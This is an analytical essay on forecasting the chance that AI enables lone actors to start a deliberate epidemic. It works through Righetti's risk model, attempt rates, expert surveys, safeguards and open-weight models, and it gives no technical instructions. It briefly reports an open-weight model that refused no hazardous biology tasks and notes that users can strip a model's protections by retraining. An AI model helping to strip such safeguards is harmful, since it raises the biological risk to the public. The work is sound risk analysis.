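The rule of three and the heavy-tail estimates both assume that the danger stays the same. Clauset and Woodard acknowledge that this is unlikely in the long run, because technology, population, culture and politics all change. A past rate of attacks goes out of date when the number of people able to try, the attempt rate or the success rate changes. Better tools, population growth, wider education or the spread of an idea, as with vehicle attacks, can cause such a change.

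Only the years since such a change are direct evidence of the new danger, and a few years are very weak evidence. ChatGPT has been available for about four years. If nobody has used AI to carry out a given kind of catastrophic attack in that time, the exact version of the rule of three rules out only a yearly chance above 53 per cent. For models that have been available for a year, it rules out only a chance above 95 per cent. It would be unreasonable to think the danger is that high, but the reasons have to come from evidence other than the lack of attacks since those models appeared.

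Sceptics reply that people have often said before that the old record no longer applies. In 1946 the physicist J. Robert Oppenheimer warned that three or four men could smuggle in the parts of an atomic bomb and destroy New York. Thirty years later Theodore Taylor, another nuclear physicist, said it would be comparatively easy to steal material and make a bomb. In 1996 the historian Walter Laqueur thought some terrorist groups would almost certainly use weapons of mass destruction in the foreseeable future. Mueller, who collected these warnings for the Cato Institute, sees the same mistake in predictions about states. John F. Kennedy thought 10, 15 or 20 countries might have a nuclear capacity by 1964, but only five had tested a weapon by then.

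The sceptics' best argument is that the false alarms came from faulty reasoning. People who gave these warnings mostly inferred that somebody would carry out an attack because somebody could, and they overlooked how few people wanted to and how much could go wrong in an attempt. If a warning about AI relies on the same inference, that inference's poor record is a good reason to discount the warning.

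Some of the warnings were conditional, however. Allison predicted nuclear terrorism "on the current path", and governments did not simply stay on that path. According to Lugar, a programme he started with Senator Sam Nunn helped destroy 6,624 nuclear warheads in the former Soviet Union. Prevention can also hide the danger because, as LaFree notes, policymakers learn less about how serious a threat was when police stop the attackers early. But a warning can't be tested if it counts as right when an attack happens and as heeded when one doesn't. To make a warning useful, forecasters have to say in advance what else should happen if the danger is real, such as a rise in failed attempts.

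The critics' strongest argument is that past attackers faced limits that AI may remove. Righetti argues that technical barriers currently make it very unlikely that a lone attacker could start an epidemic, and that future AI systems could weaken those barriers. The history of nuclear warnings is a poor guide to this risk, because a terrorist who wants a nuclear bomb needs rare material that advice cannot replace, while advice might be enough for an attacker who lacks only skill. Aum Shinrikyo's failures with biological weapons do not show that a similar group with a much better adviser would fail.

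The critics still have to show that the barriers are falling in practice. People also expected printed manuals, the internet and cheaper laboratory tools to make such attacks common, but they have remained rare. The laboratory trial with mid-2025 models found no clear sign that the barriers are falling, though its results may not apply to today's models.

The sceptics' evidence is mainly about the attempt rate, because many people had the means for simple attacks during the decades with few attacks and did not use them. Critics mainly argue about the success rate and the number of people able to try. A forecaster can therefore start with the old attempt rate, adjust it for people who never tried because they expected to fail, and make new estimates of the other two factors from tests of what people can do with current AI systems.

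## A worked forecast: AI and biological attack by lone actors

In 2025, Righetti, a researcher at the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), took roughly this approach to attacks in which one person or a very small group tries to start an epidemic. His model is the fullest public attempt to account for the scarcity of attackers in a forecast of AI misuse. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (2025) lists it among the early attempts to turn tests of AI systems into estimates of risk.

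The main forecast is that AI could raise the yearly chance of such an epidemic from 0.15 per cent to about 1 per cent. It assumes that a randomised trial has found that AI enables an extra ten in every 100 science graduates to make a known virus in a laboratory within three months, and that AI also helps with planning the rest of the attack. The laboratory trial with mid-2025 models found no gain of that size, though today's models are far more capable.

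### Six factors

The model is a single multiplication:

*expected deaths per year = people × laboratory success × operational success × attempt rate × chance of an epidemic × deaths per epidemic*

"People" means everyone in the world with enough education and money to conceivably make an attempt. Righetti divides them into about 150,000 people with doctorates in laboratory biology, 20 million with bachelor's degrees in science, technology, engineering or mathematics ("science graduates" from here on), and 200 million others. He estimated these numbers from American education and wealth statistics, so they are among the better-supported ones in the model.

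Laboratory success is the share of each group who could make a known virus in a working laboratory if they tried. Operational success is the share of those people who would also complete the rest of the attack without being caught. An attack counts as an epidemic if it kills at least 10,000 people. Righetti puts the chance of that at 20 per cent, with a plausible range of 10 to 40 per cent. He bases the number of deaths on natural epidemics and puts the average at 2.5 million.

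Experts disagree most about how likely a lone actor is to succeed in the laboratory. Some told Righetti that most novices could do the work with online resources and courses, while others thought that even a biologist with a doctorate would struggle outside their own speciality. He estimated the chance of success at 20 per cent for biologists, with a range of 5 to 50 per cent, and at 1 per cent for science graduates, with a range of 0.1 to 4 per cent.

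Multiplying the first three factors gives the number of people who could carry out such an attack today. Righetti estimates 89,000, with a range of 23,000 to 405,000, rising to 981,000 in the AI scenario. Almost none of these people would ever want to attack, so the forecast depends heavily on the attempt rate.

### How long people persist

Laboratory success depends partly on how long people keep trying. Righetti counts an attempt only if someone puts in at least a month of serious effort, and estimates how many of those people keep going.

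| Months of effort | Share still trying | Plausible range |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | |
| 3 | 32% | 20–60% |
| 6 | 16% | 7–40% |
| 12 | 8% | 2–30% |
| 24 | 4% | 1–20% |

The share halves each time the duration doubles. Klempner later proposed much the same rule without evidence. Righetti's evidence includes 13 plots involving CBRN weapons and 14 other plots by lone actors, mostly with explosives. At least 23 per cent of the CBRN plots and 7 per cent of the others lasted a year. Experts and forecasters in a survey put the share at 5 to 8 per cent. As a rough check, Righetti also looked at how quickly people drop out of diet trials and online courses and give up their New Year's resolutions.

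Data from these plots could understate or overstate how long people persist. Many plots ended because the police arrested someone who might have continued for years. But a person who loses interest after six weeks seldom comes to anyone's attention, so the collections probably contain too many persistent people.

Righetti uses a hypothetical example to show why persistence matters. Suppose ten people start, but eight stop after one month and only two work for three. One month of work gives a 10 per cent chance of success, and three months give 50 per cent. The expected number of successes is 8 × 0.1 + 2 × 0.5, or 1.8. If AI lets people do three months' work in one, all ten have a 50 per cent chance and the expected number rises to five. This happens without anyone becoming more determined, because people who give up after a month have already done enough work to have the higher chance of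 success, so their giving up protects the public less.

This also means a modest improvement in AI might have little effect. Righetti calculated from the survey's median answers that people who persist for at least a year would account for 63 per cent of all successes among science graduates. To change the total much, AI would have to be effective for the far larger number who quit within three to six months.

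The model keeps persistence fixed. A chatbot might also make people persist longer, by encouraging them or producing quick signs of progress, in which case the estimates would be too low.

### Estimating the attempt rate

Righetti assumes that each year 0.3 in a million biologists would try to start an epidemic, compared with 0.03 in a million science graduates and 0.01 in a million others. Nobody has ever deliberately caused an epidemic in this way, so he estimated these rates from other events, known as reference classes.

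| Comparison | Rate per million people per year | How Righetti treated it |
|---|---|---|
| Science graduates known to have pursued biological agents other than toxins, 1993–2024 | 0.01 | A reasonable guide |
| Plots to kill an American president since 1945 | 0.1 in the main text, 0.002 in the appendix | A reasonable guide |
| Public mass shootings in the United States | 0.015 | Too high |
| Airline pilots who crashed deliberately | 0.3 | Too high |
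| People with beliefs that might justify an epidemic, times the share who act on such beliefs | 0.00002 to 0.01 | Too low |
| Survey answers about science graduates | 0.01 to 100 | Too high |

The figure in the first row rests on little evidence. A database lists 48 cases of individuals pursuing biological agents over about 30 years. Righetti set aside the 35 that involved toxins, and about half of the people in the other 13 seem to have had a science degree. Dividing 6.5 cases by 21 million graduates and 30 years gives 0.01 cases per million graduates per year. Rose Hadshar's stricter review of the historical cases counted only those since 1970 in which the attackers might have chosen an epidemic if they could have caused one. It found one strong case, Aum Shinrikyo, and six doubtful ones, together equivalent to about 2.5 cases.

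The comparison with presidential assassinations contains a mistake. Righetti's main text gives a rate of 32 plots per 400 million person-years, or about 0.1 per million. But his appendix counts those 32 plots among an average of 175 million adults over nearly 80 years, which is about 14 billion person-years. The correct rate is therefore one plot per 430 million person-years, or about 0.002 per million.

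The mistake matters because the model's rate for science graduates, 0.03, is about three times the figure in the first row and a third of the uncorrected figure in the second. The same kind of midpoint between 0.01 and 0.002 would be about 0.005. The appendix's final best guess is lower still, at one in a billion, or 0.001 per million, with a range from 0.0002 to 0.02. The model's rate for science graduates is 30 times that best guess and above the top of the range.

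The record also leaves out people who gave up and plots that the police did not publicise, so the true rate may be higher. For one poison, Righetti found about eight public incidents in the United States this century, or one every three years, but some experts believed that more than ten people a year had tried to use it. If attempts to cause an epidemic are equally well hidden, the recorded rate should be multiplied by about 30.

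One way to test the rates is to count the attempts they imply. If they apply to everyone in each group, biologists start an average of 0.045 attempts a year, science graduates 0.6 and other people two. That is about 2.6 attempts a year worldwide, or nearly 80 in 30 years, compared with 48 recorded cases of individuals pursuing biological agents, or 13 excluding toxins. Most of the people making the implied attempts would have no relevant training and might give up before anyone noticed. Even so, for the model to be right, a large number of attempts must have failed without leaving a public trace.

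The rate for biologists has the opposite problem, because it implies one attempt every 22 years and a single case can make it look right or wrong. Righetti cites the 2001 anthrax letters, but whether they should count is a matter of judgement, since they could not have started an epidemic.

### Redoing the sum

Anyone can check the main result from the central values in Righetti's report. For science graduates today, the expected number of attacks in a year is

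*20,000,000 × 0.01 × 0.26 × 0.00000003 ≈ 0.0016*

or 1.6 in a thousand years. The table repeats this for each group. Where two values appear, the second is for the AI scenario.

| | Biologists | Science graduates | Others |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 150,000 | 20 million | 200 million |
| Laboratory success | 20% → 40% | 1% → 11% | 0.1% → 1% |
| Operational success | 65% | 26% | 26% |
| Attempts per million per year | 0.3 | 0.03 → 0.06 | 0.01 → 0.02 |
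| Attacks per 1,000 years, today | 5.9 | 1.6 | 0.5 |
| Attacks per 1,000 years, with AI | 11.7 | 34.3 | 10.4 |

The total is 7.9 attacks per thousand years today and 56.4 with AI. One in five causes an epidemic, so the yearly chance of an epidemic rises from about 0.16 per cent to 1.1 per cent. Righetti's own figures, from simulations that vary all the factors at once, are 0.15 per cent today (range 0.02 to 1.4) and 1.05 per cent with AI (range 0.15 to 12.75).

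The row for operational success needs a correction. The executive summary gives slightly different numbers and labels them as the share of people who would be caught or stopped. That label would imply about 280,000 capable people today, three times Righetti's own total, so the numbers must be the share who succeed. He also writes that he raised the figure for non-experts to 50 per cent, but his table has 26. Using 50 per cent would raise the AI result from 1.1 per cent to about 2.

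AI also changes who the likely attackers are. Biologists account for 74 per cent of expected attacks today but only 21 per cent in the AI scenario, in which science graduates account for 61 per cent.

### More skill or more attempts?

The AI scenario changes the attempt rate as well as the skill. Righetti doubles the rate for everyone except biologists, on the grounds that more people might try if they knew AI had made success much more likely. Separating the two changes gives four possible results for the yearly chance of an epidemic:

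| | Attempt rate unchanged | Non-experts' attempt rate doubled |
|---|---|---|
| Today's skills | 0.16% | 0.20% |
| Skills with AI | 0.68% | 1.13% |

If AI improved people's skills but nobody became more willing to try, the chance would rise to about 0.7 per cent. Nearly half of the full increase therefore depends on more people trying.

However, extra attempts add little risk by themselves. Doubling them adds only 0.04 percentage points with today's skills, because nearly all of the new attempts would fail, but 0.45 points with AI. Righetti stresses this interaction and warns that a forecast that leaves it out could greatly underestimate the risk.

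The doubling is an assumption, and no study has measured how the attempt rate responds to better tools. If attempts by non-experts rose fivefold, the result would be about 2.5 per cent. The model also doubles biologists' laboratory success but, oddly, leaves their attempt rate unchanged. Doubling that rate as well would give about 1.4 per cent.

How much AI raises the chance also depends on the attempt rate in each group. With the appendix's rate of 0.001 per million for science graduates, and a proportionately lower rate for the less educated group, AI would only about double the chance, from 0.12 to 0.26 per cent, and biologists would remain the main danger. If biologists were instead no more likely to attack than other science graduates, AI would multiply the chance by 17, from a starting point of 0.05 per cent.

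### Medians and averages

Righetti reports 2,000 expected deaths a year today and 14,000 with AI, but multiplying his central values gives about 4,000 and 28,000. The figures differ because the ones he reports are medians, the middle results of many simulations. "Expected deaths" ordinarily means the average, which is far higher than the median when a few simulations produce enormous death tolls.

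The same applies to the probabilities. Someone who thinks the yearly chance could be anywhere from 0.15 to 13 per cent should average over the possibilities, weighting each by how likely it is. If Righetti's range for the AI scenario follows a lognormal curve, the skewed shape he uses for many of his inputs, the average is about 2.6 per cent. For today it is about 0.35 per cent. Uncertainty about rare disasters therefore raises the appropriate forecast above the median estimate, unless there is good reason to rule out the worst cases.

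### What other forecasters expect

Six experts and five superforecasters (people with a record of unusually accurate forecasts) reviewed the model in March and April 2025. Their median estimate was a rise from 0.1 per cent a year (range 0.01 to 1) to 0.6 per cent (range 0.1 to 3.3). Taken separately, the experts expected a threefold rise, from 0.2 to 0.6 per cent, compared with Righetti's sevenfold rise.

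This agreement is weaker support than independent estimates would be, because the reviewers read a draft with Righetti's reasoning and estimates before giving their own. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) warns that experts who see a finished model may move their estimates towards it, an effect called anchoring. The medians also hide large disagreements between reviewers, some of whom gave ranges that did not overlap.

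A larger survey avoided this problem by asking people who had not seen Righetti's estimates. For the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting LLM-enabled biorisk and the efficacy of safeguards*, Williams and colleagues asked 46 experts and 22 superforecasters in 2025 about the chance that a human-caused epidemic would kill more than 100,000 people in 2028. The experts' medians were:

| Situation | Chance in 2028 |
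|---|---|
| No assumption about AI | 0.3% |
| AI matches a top team of virologists on a test of laboratory troubleshooting | 1.5% |
| AI enables half of non-experts to make a known virus | 1.25% |
| The same, with safeguards on AI and checks by suppliers of synthetic DNA | 0.4% |

These figures are not directly comparable with Righetti's, because they cover any human cause and require ten times as many deaths. But in the third row, the surveyed experts give skill a smaller effect than Righetti's calculation does. That calculation would give at least 3.6 per cent if half of all science graduates had the skill. The experts may have expected fewer people to try, or more of them to fail for other reasons.

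Most respondents thought AI would not match the virologists until after 2030, but OpenAI's o3 model already did when the institute tested it in April 2025. Even so, a later survey suggests that the experts' forecast should not now be 1.5 per cent.

Parry, Williams and colleagues, in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, surveyed 77 forecasters and experts after o3 had passed the test. Their median estimate of the chance of a large human-caused outbreak in 2028 was still 0.3 per cent. Perhaps they didn't know about the test result, or thought answering questions about laboratory work mattered less than the earlier respondents had supposed. People may also change a forecast that depends on a test result once they see what an AI that passes the test can and cannot do.

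Three months later, 65 of them answered again after learning the results of the laboratory trial with mid-2025 models. The median fell to 0.2 per cent. Twenty-six people lowered their estimates, 30 left them unchanged and nine raised them. Among the 15 who had predicted the trial most accurately, the median fell from 0.18 to 0.10 per cent.

The virologists' predictions were the least accurate. Their median forecast was that 40 per cent of the novices with AI would finish the core tasks, while the superforecasters expected 16 per cent and the actual figure was 5 per cent. This was one trial with small groups, but it is a reason to be cautious about the experts' estimates of laboratory success in Righetti's model.

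Parry and colleagues also asked what a future trial would imply if 25 per cent of novices succeeded with AI and only 5 per cent without it. The median risk only about doubled, from 0.3 to 0.7 per cent, despite the fivefold difference in success. In Righetti's calculation, the yearly chance also about doubles, from 0.16 to 0.33 per cent, if laboratory success rises fivefold for everyone except biologists and the attempt rate stays the same. The increase is less than fivefold because biologists, whose skill has not changed, account for most of the starting risk.

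After seeing the trial results, the respondents expected 7 per cent of novices with AI to succeed in a repeat in 2026 and 11 per cent in 2030. Those predictions may be too low, because earlier forecasters underestimated how quickly AI would improve on written tests.

### Testing the model

Forecasters can check a model of ordinary cybercrime against real attacks and correct it. In *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026) point out that nobody can do this for a biological epidemic, because the record contains effectively no attempts, no one has observed a complete success, and the number of deaths is hypothetical. They conclude that the inputs to such models are organised expert opinion, which more surveys can refine but not validate. They tried to derive a safety threshold for biological risk this way and decided the evidence was too weak to support a number.

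That criticism applies to Righetti's totals more than to his method. Someone who says the risk is "low" has also made assumptions about how many people would try and how many would succeed. Because Righetti wrote his assumptions down, the reviewers could dispute them one at a time, and readers can find the mistakes described above.

The factors also depend on one another, as Mueller's obstacles to nuclear terrorism do, because people who succeed in the laboratory will probably do better than average at the later stages. Righetti tried to allow for this by estimating operational success only among people who had already succeeded in the laboratory. This makes the multiplication valid, but the estimate is still a guess. AI could also weaken the connection by giving laboratory skill to impatient or careless people, who may do worse at the later stages than today's skilled people.

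Intent and skill may be connected too. In Schuurman and Carthy's data, attackers had less self-control than other extremists, which suggests that people who want to start an epidemic may be less capable than others with the same degree. Righetti assumes instead that expertise makes biologists more likely to want to attack, because they know more about the possibility and have a better chance of success. Both effects could be real, and the model has no formal way to weigh them.

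Some errors would make the result too low. Anterola and colleagues note that if an attacker can complete a stage in more than one way, a model that includes only one underestimates the chance of success. Two independent ways with a 20 per cent chance each give a combined chance of 36 per cent (1 − 0.8 × 0.8). The model also treats attempts as independent of one another. If people imitate successful attacks, as they did with hijackings, the first deliberate epidemic could raise the attempt rate far above any rate in the reference classes.

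The model excludes organised groups and states. Righetti chose lone actors without expert training because he thought AI would make the most difference to them, since several earlier studies had judged that skilled individuals and moderately resourced groups might already succeed. If those studies are right, leaving out groups makes the model underestimate today's danger more than the increase from AI. But Aum Shinrikyo had money and trained scientists and still failed with biological weapons, so AI might help such a group a great deal.

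*Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk* considers organised actors in wartime and also rates attempts, success and severity separately. It rates a rise in the success rate as at least likely in two of the three ways it expects AI to have an effect, and gives lower confidence ratings to a rise in attempts or severity. These ratings are verbal, so they cannot be added to Righetti's percentages, but they do show that his 1 per cent estimate covers one kind of attacker, not biological attacks as a whole.

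### Safeguards and open-weight models

In the survey by Williams and colleagues, the experts' forecast fell from 1.25 to 0.4 per cent with both safeguards in place, which removes about nine-tenths of the increase they expected from AI. But the lower forecast assumed that the most capable models would stay closed, meaning that people could use them only through a company that can refuse requests and suspend accounts.

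That assumption no longer looks safe. According to Epoch AI, the best open-weight models have been about four months behind the best closed ones since January 2026 on its index of general ability. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from Britain's AI Security Institute, put the gap at four to seven months for cyberattack skills, down from six to ten months through most of 2025. Neither figure measures help with laboratory work. However, The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* reports that the non-profit SaferAI tested a leading Chinese open-weight model and found that it was only a few months behind on biology tasks too and refused none of the hazardous ones.

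The model gives a rough estimate of how much risk such a short lead prevents. In Righetti's AI scenario, the yearly chance of an epidemic rises by about one percentage point. Suppose a closed model reaches that level of ability with safeguards that work perfectly, and an open-weight model catches up four months later. The safeguards would have prevented about a third of a percentage point of risk in total. After that, the full extra risk of one point a year would begin, unless something else had changed by then.

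This calculation probably understates the value of safeguards on closed models. Running a large open-weight model takes equipment and some technical knowledge, and many people will use whichever chatbot is most familiar. Someone who would give up within three months may also give up after a refusal. However, Anterola and colleagues argue that open weights can do more harm than an unrestricted public service, because users can retrain the model and remove its protections.

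Four months is also useful if governments and companies spend it on protections that work whichever AI model an attacker has. The risk model multiplies its factors, so halving any one halves the final risk. Checks by DNA suppliers make operational success less likely, while early detection of outbreaks and ready stocks of vaccine reduce the chance of an epidemic and the number of deaths. The 0.4 per cent forecast was for supplier checks and closed AI models together, so it does not show how well the checks would work alone.

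The attempt rate can also still be influenced when open-weight models are available. In Righetti's scenario, it doubles because people believe that AI has made success likely, and they could believe this before it is true. Al-Qaeda took up biological weapons after reading Western warnings about how simple they were to make. With today's skills, people who made this mistake would mostly fail. Once AI gives people the skill, the same exaggeration would be much more dangerous. Preventing the doubling would then reduce the risk by about 0.45 percentage points every year, more than the four months' lead would.
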